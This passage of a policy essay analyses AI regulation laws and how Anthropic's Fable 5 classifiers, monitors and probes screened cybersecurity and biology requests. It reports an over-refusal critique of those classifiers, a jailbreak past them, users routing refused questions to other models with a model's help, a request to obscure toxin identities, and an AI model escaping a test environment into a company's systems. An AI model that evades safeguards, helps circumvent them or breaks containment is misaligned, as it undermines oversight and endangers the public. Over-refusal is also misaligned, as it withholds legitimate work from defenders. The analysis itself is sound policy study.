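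Ball's example comes from the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o, when a researcher pointed a phone camera at his own face and asked the model to guess his emotional state. The EU AI Act prohibits using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The same request about the same face may therefore be lawful at home and unlawful in an office. Ball thinks this is absurd, because a colleague may lawfully read that face without a machine.

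That objection overlooks the difference between a manager who reads one face in a meeting and an employer who has software read every face all day. A legislature may reasonably want to forbid only the second, though a ban on the use covers both if both involve AI. The example still shows how little the call reveals, because its legality depends on where the user is, which the provider may not know.

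Ball took the complaint about breadth further in his 2025 paper with Ramakrishnan. Their test case is HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered until mid-March 2025 and whose framework at least a dozen states had proposed. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that makes certain decisions about consumers, including those on jobs and loans. But it defined a decision too broadly, as anything that could materially affect a person's access to an opportunity or its terms. A small firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment because an algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the same could have been true of an employer who drafted a job description with a language model.

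They acknowledge that a court might well have rejected such readings. But before any court rules, a business has to decide whether to write the assessment, and the cautious choice might be not to use the tool at all. They worry that this would keep ordinary firms from experimenting with AI, and they expect much of AI's economic benefit to come from those experiments.

### Texas: what did the company intend?

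Texas passed *H.B. No. 149*, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, instead of HB 1709, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover any general-purpose assistant. According to the law firm Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, the definition includes any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, including content and recommendations. The law also applies to any company whose product Texans use.

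The prohibitions are much narrower than the definition. Section 552.052 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* forbids developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to another person or criminal activity. The section on constitutional rights is narrower still because it requires "sole intent".

If a general assistant encourages a distressed user to self-harm, its maker has not broken section 552.052 unless it aimed at that result, even if the call is appalling. A person who builds a companion on the same model and instructs it to push lonely people towards self-harm has broken the section, perhaps before the first conversation. The two conversations could be word for word the same. The evidence that distinguishes the cases is in instructions, design documents and internal messages, which investigators can demand but a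 safety classifier never receives.

This focus on the developer's aim avoids the problem of ambiguous calls by making the individual call almost irrelevant. It is fair to developers, who can't control every answer, but it requires little of them. A company that knows its assistant sometimes encourages violence and does nothing is careless, but under the wording it is doubtful that carelessness can amount to an intentional aim. The EU's ban on nudification tools takes the opposite approach to a similar problem, because it also covers providers that lack adequate safeguards against a foreseeable result.

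The phishing email falls outside section 552.052 for a different reason. The thief has already decided to commit a crime, so the assistant isn't encouraging anyone, and its maker didn't aim to. Ordinary fraud law applies to the thief, which is roughly what Perault wants.

One provision, section 552.053, does apply to a customer's use. It forbids government bodies to use or deploy AI that evaluates people by their behaviour or personal characteristics with the intent to give them a social score. A city office that asked a general assistant to grade residents in this way could come under the ban, even if the assistant's maker had no such purpose. Here too, the call alone doesn't establish the relevant intent, because a sociology student might paste in the same table and ask for the same grades.

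### Colorado: was there a decision?

Colorado chose a different test in the law that replaced its 2024 AI act, which never took effect. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 act on 27 April 2026, and that Governor Jared Polis then signed the replacement. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

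The new act concerns "consequential decisions", meaning decisions about a person's access, selection or pay in areas such as employment, education, housing, lending, insurance and health care. It covers technology that processes personal data and produces output that "materially influences" such a decision. The output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The act doesn't cover incidental or clerical uses.

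Of the three people who typed "rank these five CVs", the student falls outside the act, since there is no job and no decision. The firm that ranks its applicants every day is the clearest case for coverage. The recruiter who does it once, whose position under EU law is uncertain, is easier to classify here because the act applies to decisions and doesn't require repeated use. If the ranking leads the recruiter to drop two candidates, it has influenced a consequential decision, even though it was a single call.

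Under the act, using a tool to organise information for a human reader is not a consequential decision if the tool produces no ranking, score or other inference that influences the result. An assistant could put the CVs into a common layout in one call without triggering the act, then trigger it by ranking them in the next. The EU's exceptions cannot separate these two calls because they apply to whole systems.

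Colorado does, in effect, allow a single call to matter, but it relies on the employer, which knows about the vacancy, to recognise that call. The employer must notify applicants that it uses such technology, and a public notice is enough. It has thirty days to explain the technology's role to anyone it rejects, and the applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. The employer must also keep records for three years. This arrangement is weak because an employer may not know what its recruiter typed into a chat window, and a rejected applicant is even less likely to find out.

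The act makes a large exception for general assistants. It excludes technology that answers consumers' questions or generates content for them in natural language, provided that the technology is "not contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision and that an acceptable use policy prohibits that use. As in the EU, the maker can meet the second condition by writing such a policy and still let the assistant rank CVs.

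The scope of the exclusion depends largely on who counts as "a person". If the term includes the recruiter or the employer, the exclusion stops applying once either of them intends to use the assistant for hiring. If it refers only to the supplier, an employer that ignores the policy is using a technology outside the act and owes applicants no notice. Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race*, a law firm's summary of the bill, describes the exclusion in terms of marketing and contracts, which fits the second reading better. In favor of the first reading, the act preserves an employer's liability for using a decision tool in ways its developer never intended, so its drafters clearly had such uses in mind. The first reading seems more sensible because it doesn't benefit employers that ignore the policy, but the text doesn't settle the question. On either reading,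 the employer remains liable under existing discrimination law.

The maker of the assistant faces much less legal risk. Its documentation duties apply only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the product for such decisions, and in a discrimination case it is liable only for uses it intended or provided for. The act does not require it to monitor calls for signs that the assistant is being used for recruitment.

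Ball and Ramakrishnan's two examples suggest that Colorado's law is not as broad as they feared. The act's exclusion for advertising should cover the social media post, and drafting a job description is not a decision about any particular person. To narrow the law, however, the legislature had to list many things that are not automated decision-making technology, including calculators, spell-checkers and firewalls. It exempted spreadsheets only if a human does the analysis and they contain no machine learning or language model. A definition based on use initially covers nearly all office software, and each exclusion is then open to dispute.

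The state's attorney general must adopt rules on notices and human review by 1 January and may also clarify "materially influence". An interim draft of 6 October contained a presumption about when output has that influence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) wants the presumption narrowed to match the statute. Crenshaw also objects that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding.

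California's rules, which start on the same day, cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If a recruiter understands the tool's ranking, also reads the CVs and has authority to choose differently, the same call to the model would fall outside California's rules but could still fall within Colorado's.

Neither state's rules on automated decisions cover the phishing email or the question about cell cultures, because neither request leads to a decision about somebody's job or loan. The rules apply to organisations that make recognisable decisions and can be required to explain them, so they don't protect against a stranger who hides the purpose of a request.

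### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would start with the developer instead. Their proposal is meant for the most advanced AI and leaves out narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims. Some of the dangers that concern them do not come from the user's purpose. If a model deceives or blackmails the person using it, a rule addressed to that person makes little sense, because the flaw arose in training and the user has no good way to detect it.

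They think a threshold based on the model's properties would also miss too much. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming. It would almost certainly have fallen below the computation threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Models like it also improve when they have more time to work on an answer, so the computation used to train them does not determine what they can do on a given call.

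Companies change more slowly than models, and only five to ten companies in the United States develop frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare them with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A law could require these companies to report regularly on new dangerous capabilities and the precautions they have taken. Regulators would not have to decide what counts as a new model or what each request is for.

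The company would still have to judge requests, and the proposal leaves open how strictly the law should supervise those judgements. The proposal's advantage is that the company can see far more than one call. The company can compare accounts, change its safeguards and investigate its own staff, and a regulator can ask what it found.

A company might try to stay under the threshold by splitting its research spending among subsidiaries, but American law already has ways of treating linked firms as one, and with so few firms at the frontier the attempt would be easy to notice. The spread of dangerous capabilities to smaller developers is a more serious problem. A firm that spends far less than $1 billion a year could one day offer a model that gives real help with a biological weapon, and the regime would not cover that firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest investing heavily in more resilient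 infrastructure if that happens, but they admit they have no very good answer for how to regulate such developers.

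## Cybersecurity requests: Claude Fable 5 and the export controls of June 2026

A law aimed at AI companies would still leave them to judge requests. Anthropic had to do this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, whose underlying network could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human expert. Anthropic released the model to the public with classifiers that screened cybersecurity requests. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls because of one reported way around the screening, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone.

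A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do something its programmers did not intend. Suppose a shop's website asks customers for a password but, because of one faulty line, skips the check when the password is very long. If a programmer asks a model to look for such mistakes, a useful answer gives the line, the input that triggers the mistake and the result. The shop's programmer needs these facts to repair the line and test the repair, and a thief needs the same facts to log in as somebody else. Publishing the repair can also help the thief, since attackers can sometimes use a security patch to work out an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. Even so, Anthropic points to a long-held view among security professionals that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers.

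Writing an exploit is more dangerous than finding the flaw, but neither proves bad intent. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems, and a working exploit shows that a flaw matters. The code doesn't show "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", which is how Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one.

### How Fable 5 handled a request

Fable 5 is the same trained network as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. The company considered Fable fit for public release because of the safeguards around it.

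Safety classifiers checked each request to Fable 5, and the model's answer, for signs of a dangerous cybersecurity task. If they flagged something, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and the user received a notice of the switch. Other classifiers did the same for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model. According to an Anthropic guide, customers who reached Fable through their own software had to set up this fallback themselves. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

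Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides requests into three ranges. Benign requests pose no apparent danger. Ambiguous requests clearly concern security but could be defensive, such as a search for vulnerabilities. Harmful requests are plainly dangerous, such as an instruction to build a chain of exploits. Anthropic set the classifiers to block the ambiguous and harmful ranges, as well as requests that were probably benign but had a small chance of being harmful. It calls this last group the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so only requests that looked very clearly safe got through.

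The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic reasons that many jailbreaks only slightly extend what a user can get past the classifiers. If the classifiers already block many harmless requests that are close to harmful ones, a weak jailbreak gets the user an answer to one of those harmless requests, but not an exploit.

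A wide margin makes sense when a single answer could do great damage, under the rule of weighing expected harm against the burden on honest senders. Fallback strengthens the case, because a programmer who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 loses less than one who gets a refusal. But the thief may get an answer from Opus 4.8 too, in which case the block prevents only the harm that Fable's answer would have added, and that may be close to none if both models can find the flaw.

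After Fable's return in July, Anthropic published a finer scheme with four categories. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power stations, help attackers far more than defenders. "High-risk dual use" covers penetration testing and exploit development, which are everyday work for professionals but which Fable also blocked. "Low-risk dual use" includes looking for flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic meant to allow many of these requests but still blocked a large fraction of them as part of the margin. The benign category includes debugging, installing patches, analysing logs and taking malware apart to see how it works.

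The high-risk category also includes finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. A classifier can hardly recognise this from the request, because two programmers may send the same instruction with different files, and nobody knows how well hidden a flaw is until someone has found it, so checking the answer is more likely to work.

What counts as well hidden also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A model that could have found it then, when no other tool could, would have helped an attacker greatly, but the same answer would add nothing today because every scanner detects it.

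The phishing email about the project deadline doesn't fit these categories well. Anthropic prohibits phishing that delivers malware, but its cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud without malware. The thief doesn't mention malware when he requests the text, even if he has some ready to attach.

### Launch, suspension and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a wide range of harmful tasks. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test, and said that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

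Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Tech Policy Press reported that the finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. According to an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

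On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied wherever that person lived and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to recalling a product used by "hundreds of millions of people" because of one narrow potential jailbreak.

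Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

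### The government's grounds and the company's account

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern. A Reuters report, published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, confirms that officials feared diversion to military intelligence in China and Russia in particular.

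Under these provisions, the department for the first time treated a model itself as something it could control and remote access as an export. In three earlier advisory opinions, it had said that using software over the internet without receiving the underlying code or technology was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The department often sends companies private letters of this kind about semiconductors, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

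Anthropic mainly replied that the bypass had given nobody anything new. In its tests, many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, spotted the same flaws as Fable. All eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company therefore placed the finding in its safety margin, as routine defensive work that the classifiers blocked only as a precaution.

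If the tests are right, suspending Fable did little to hinder attackers, who could have done the same work that evening with another model. But the tests are Anthropic's own, and the company gave no success rates for the weaker models. An official could also reasonably worry more about what others might obtain by developing the Amazon researchers' method than about what those researchers had obtained. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and the government published no evidence to the contrary. Researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. That assessment makes it hard to argue that Fable went on sale with poor safeguards.

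Some of the dispute was about Anthropic's conduct. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official told reporters that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns and had lost its trust.

The two sides also had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with partners including Amazon. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores, and by Anthropic's account the Amazon finding would belong at or near that level. Because Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, that rating is not independent support for its position.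 Still, with such a scale, officials would have had to say which score they disagreed with.

### From nationality back to the call

The concern was that foreign military intelligence would use the model. A request to check a program for flaws doesn't reveal whether the answer will go to a bank or an intelligence service, and Lutnick's order relied on nationality instead. Nationality is a poor guide to how someone will use a model. The order covered a Canadian working for an American firm but not an American criminal, and a foreign intelligence service could presumably have found an American to open an account. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so the model was suspended for everyone, although the concern was about only a few users.

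The technical remedy was a new classifier for individual calls, which Anthropic trained on the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That is a good result against a known method, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would block other methods. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities according to Anthropic's own tests, so the new classifier probably did more to restore confidence in the safeguards than to keep this information from attackers.

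Honest users paid for it. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some of them found coding more restricted after July than before the suspension. (The article discloses that Andrew Ng, the company's founder, sits on Amazon's board.)

### Detection from inside the model

A more accurate classifier would allow a smaller margin, and accuracy has improved. Many monitors give the text of a conversation to a second language model, which is slow and takes a lot of computation when the first model is working as an agent, carrying out a long task through many actions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the company Reflection AI that needs less computation. It uses a small classifier, called a probe, trained to read the activations of the company's model Beam. Activations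 are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The probe updates a harm score at every word or part of a word and takes earlier messages into account. With 64 simultaneous users and an extra chip for the probe, it slowed the model's output by only 0.6%.

To test the probe, Alfano and colleagues divided records of agents' work into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language model labelled each chunk as harmful or safe, taking into account what came before it. At a setting that flagged at most 5% of harmless records, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks and a text monitor built on Kimi K3 detected 72.7%, so the probe missed about a quarter as many.

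The labels make the test easier than real use in one respect. The labelling model answered a set of policy questions about each chunk, and if it was unsure of an answer that would change the verdict, the chunk got no label and did not count. Many of the excluded chunks were probably the dual-use cases that are hardest to judge. Penetration testing, for example, counted as harmful only if it served a malicious purpose, so the probe could learn to recognise that purpose only where the record showed some sign of it.

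A 5% false-positive rate can affect a lot of people. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, including 100 attacks, and the probe catches 93 of the attacks. If it also flags 5% of the harmless sessions, it raises about 50,000 false alarms a day, and only about one flag in 540 is correct. This estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because Alfano and colleagues deliberately used challenging harmless records. If only 2% of harmless sessions resemble those records and the probe never flags the rest, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and about one flag in twelve is correct.

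Those 1,000 false alarms would mostly affect people who work in security, and the same people repeatedly. A defender who runs twenty such sessions a week could expect the probe to interrupt about one of them.

Anthropic has tried another inexpensive method on Fable 5 itself. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had the model assess the safety of each conversation right after it replied. At a 1% false positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures don't include misuse that both missed. The assessment comes too late to stop the reply, but its priority score helps human reviewers decide where to start.

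### The cost to defenders

Security professionals complained about Fable 5 from the start. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that it "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media. Another researcher found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. When the government's order then made the model unavailable, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, pointed out that the loss could hurt defence too.

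In August, Bianco (2026) made the fullest case for the defenders in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos. The penalty is the time analysts lose when a model refuses legitimate work and they have to do it by hand. His main example is from July, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and switching to GLM-5.2, which the company could run itself without such restrictions, delayed its response. Bianco adds that attackers can choose unrestricted models from the start, so the safeguards slow down only the defenders. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready.

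Anthropic had already answered part of this complaint by listing incident response, log analysis and taking malware apart as benign, so any block Fable puts on them is a mistake. A blocked request also normally falls back to a weaker model, so the defender still gets an answer, whereas Hugging Face got a refusal. These points show that Anthropic did not intend to obstruct this work, but a mistaken block still delays an analyst who is responding to an attack. Bianco also wants models to explain working exploits, which is close to the exploit development that Anthropic blocks on purpose.

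Bianco's argument about attackers is less convincing. He thinks that models anyone can download have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, defenders can use those models too and lose little besides the time it takes to switch. But if Fable is still much better at finding and exploiting flaws, blocking it hinders attackers as well as defenders. Hugging Face's experience shows that the time lost in switching can matter a great deal in an emergency, particularly for organisations that don't have its expertise in running models.

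### What changed with Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic has since narrowed what it blocks. Claude Opus 5, released in July, had the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it looks for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. Anthropic later extended this exception to Fable 5.1. Opus 5 still refuses to look for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries. Source code is the text that programmers write, and a binary is the machine-readable version that customers receive. People who repair a program normally have its source code, whereas someone who has only the binary is more often an outsider. The form of the file is therefore evidence about the sender that the classifier can get from the call itself.

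Having a program's source code is imperfect evidence of a legitimate purpose. Anyone can download the source code of an open-source program, and a hospital that wants to check a device it has bought may have only the binary.

Fable 5.1 was also better at cybersecurity than Fable 5, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin. Users could ask for more kinds of work, but the classifiers were stricter about requests close to the forbidden ones.

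Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. A classifier can block fewer requests by wrongly blocking fewer harmless ones or by letting more attacks through. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that most of the requests no longer blocked are harmless.

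Penetration testing and exploit generation remain blocked, and cybersecurity requests that trigger the classifiers still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that need more to apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. Business customers outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 in Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether the company has fixed them. The product restricts what they can do with the model, so Anthropic presumably needs to infer less from each call.

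## Dual-use biology: what request-level screening caught and let through

Anthropic began with a much broader rule for biology than for cybersecurity. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers diverted almost every biology question to a weaker model, including questions about blood tests and school biology. Anthropic defended this two months later in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its assessments indicated that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could give someone developing a weapon help they couldn't get elsewhere. Building a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, including for everyone who wanted the model for other work.

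The classifier learns what to divert from a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, though it is separate from the document that describes how Claude should behave. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced training examples from the new rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally reacted to harmful requests and dual-use research. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that the new version had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

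Students, doctors with clinical questions, and people asking about symptoms should now usually get an answer from Fable 5 itself. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5 after the revision, and Anthropic conceded that this left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

For every 100 biology questions that the first version diverted, the new one diverts about 15. We can't tell from this figure how many of those 15 are harmless, or how many dangerous questions now get through. It also reflects the easiest part of the problem. A question about cholesterol is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, so the provider risks little by answering it, whoever asks. Questions about how a toxin acts on the body are riskier, and the rules still sort those by subject. Anthropic mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists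 developed from snake venom. A chemist starting a similar project today would probably have many relevant questions diverted.

### Five research projects

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases of scientists whose work could have supported the development of biological weapons. The cases involved models other than Fable 5, most of which had narrower biology safeguards. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence about its own platform before. It also said the users in all five cases had got around its ban on use from certain countries.

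In the first case, from May 2026, a user asked Claude to help write a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The research concerned how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of severe pain, spreads and evades the immune system. The classifier blocked every exchange about the application. Such work can contribute to vaccines, and the applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do it at a military research institute. That combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate, even though Claude had given no help.

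The investigators linked the request to a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists at civilian and military institutions in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. The platform disguised the origin of its traffic and used a service whose provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing them (zero data retention). When Claude would refuse a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the operator described the job as reducing excessive refusals. Claude also edited write-ups of the chikungunya research, which now emphasised the functions that the altered virus had lost.

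The classifier stopped the calls it was built to stop, but the model still helped the same project through other calls. One was a request to change routing code, which isn't a biology question. Another involved a text about a virus losing functions, which resembles a safer kind of biology.

In the second case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the respiratory tract. Related viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. Knowing which changes matter could help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain early, or help someone create one. The researcher seemed to belong to a credible institution but connected through rented American servers and had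 registered with an anonymous email address.

All of these messages went to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that they gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. It thinks the classifiers on its stronger models forced the researcher to use these two. That may be right, but Anthropic describes no failed attempt on a stronger model, so the researcher may have chosen the weaker ones for another reason, such as price. Either way, no classifier stopped the conversation itself, so the limit on the help came from the models.

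The remaining projects met little resistance. In the third case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory that works on infectious diseases. The application proposed to study how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, disable a host defence, aiming to show that a virus without this ability is weaker. Because of that aim, the classifier let the request through. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the ability.

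The account looked suspicious, but it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. It was created with a random email address shortly before use, logged in through proxies shared with a banned network of fake accounts, and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. This evidence concerned the reseller's conduct and revealed little about the scientist, who may not have known how the reseller obtained its access.

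Opus 5 also answers the biology questions that Fable 5 diverts, so a project like this one could probably have got the same help through the fallback.

The fourth researcher catalogued venom components from many kinds of animal and built software to generate improved versions. The stated goal was new medicines, including painkillers and antidepressants, which is plausible because the blood pressure drug captopril was developed from research on snake venom. But some of the components act on targets involved in paralysis, and the toxins they derive from are under export control because they could be used as incapacitating weapons. The work was part of a state-supported programme in a place where international assessments had already raised concerns about this class of toxins.

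The fifth researcher used Claude to redesign toxins by computer for a national research programme, again mostly for therapeutic purposes. The work extended to part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a virus that causes haemorrhagic fever. When Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, the researcher told it to keep these agents' identities vague.

The classifier hardly interfered with the last two projects, and Anthropic says this was by design. The classifier was meant to keep novices from getting the information needed to make known weapons capable of catastrophe, whereas these users were experts working on new molecules. Anthropic banned their accounts in May for evading its regional restrictions, a violation it could establish without deciding what the toxins were for.

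### What outsiders can and cannot know

Anthropic doesn't assert that any of these scientists intended harm. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before publication, told the newspaper that the cases were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, but the published evidence doesn't establish that.

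Outside readers can't check the cases, including the claims about the military institute and the shared proxies, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and many of the scientific details. It had good reason to do so, since the scientists may be innocent and could be harmed if others identified them. Anthropic did give its findings on the first case to government authorities and other AI companies, which may be able to investigate further. It chose the five cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such projects are.

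In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological risks, praised the disclosure and advised readers neither to dismiss it nor to overreact. He also wrote that there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. That claim fits the criminal hacking and missile development cases in Anthropic's report better than the biology cases, where the purpose remains unknown.

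Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. A provider that treated these users' institutions as proof of a weapons project would therefore usually have been wrong. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN report by McPhillips, described all 35 as "potentially concerning activity", which makes the result sound worse than it was.

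### Can a classifier allow the benefit and prevent the harm?

Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in highly technical dual-use areas, because nobody can reliably identify the user's intent. It adds that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

The first claim is correct if honest and dishonest users send the same text, as with the phishing email, because a classifier must then treat them alike. But the toxin projects are weaker evidence for the claim than they seem, because Anthropic had never set the classifier to stop such work. Under the rules Anthropic wrote for Fable 5, which cover toxicology and molecular design, the classifier would probably have diverted both projects. It would also have diverted requests from a chemist trying to develop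 a drug like captopril. Anthropic could choose between letting projects like the first two through and diverting legitimate drug research, and it chose differently for different models.

Anthropic's claim applies to the professional questions that remain after a classifier has sorted out the easy ones, not to biology as a whole. If the August revision let through most everyday questions while still diverting dangerous ones, as Anthropic says, it increased the benefit with little loss of safety. It could do so because a question about a blood test is visibly different from one about altering a virus.

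Some of those professional requests contained hints that made a harmful purpose more likely but not certain. The chikungunya application named a military institute, and the fifth researcher asked for vague descriptions. A classifier could learn to react to both, but it would then stop some honest researchers. Armies also study mosquito-borne diseases because soldiers catch them, and scientists often hide details of unpublished work from competitors.

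Even perfect knowledge of a user's intentions may not be enough to judge the risk of a request, as Anthropic illustrates with Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that they were doing basic or defensive science. If one of them had asked a model for help and honestly explained why, the explanation would have been wrong, because the people who ran the programme intended the work for weapons.

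This example also counts against Anthropic's remedy, trusted access, because that doesn't reveal a user's intent either. A check on a Biopreparat scientist's identity and employer would have found a real scientist at a real institute. A programme for trusted users could still have kept that scientist out, but only by excluding the institute or the country. Such a rule may be justified when the possible harm is great enough, but it would also turn away many people doing ordinary science, as the 35 research efforts suggest.

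### Judging the answer instead of the asker

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a new policy on wrongdoing alongside safe-completion training, which teaches a model to give partial help when a full answer would be risky. Previously, a model refused if a user seemed to want instructions for wrongdoing. The main test is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier, for instance by giving step-by-step guidance or solving a problem that had stopped someone from going further.

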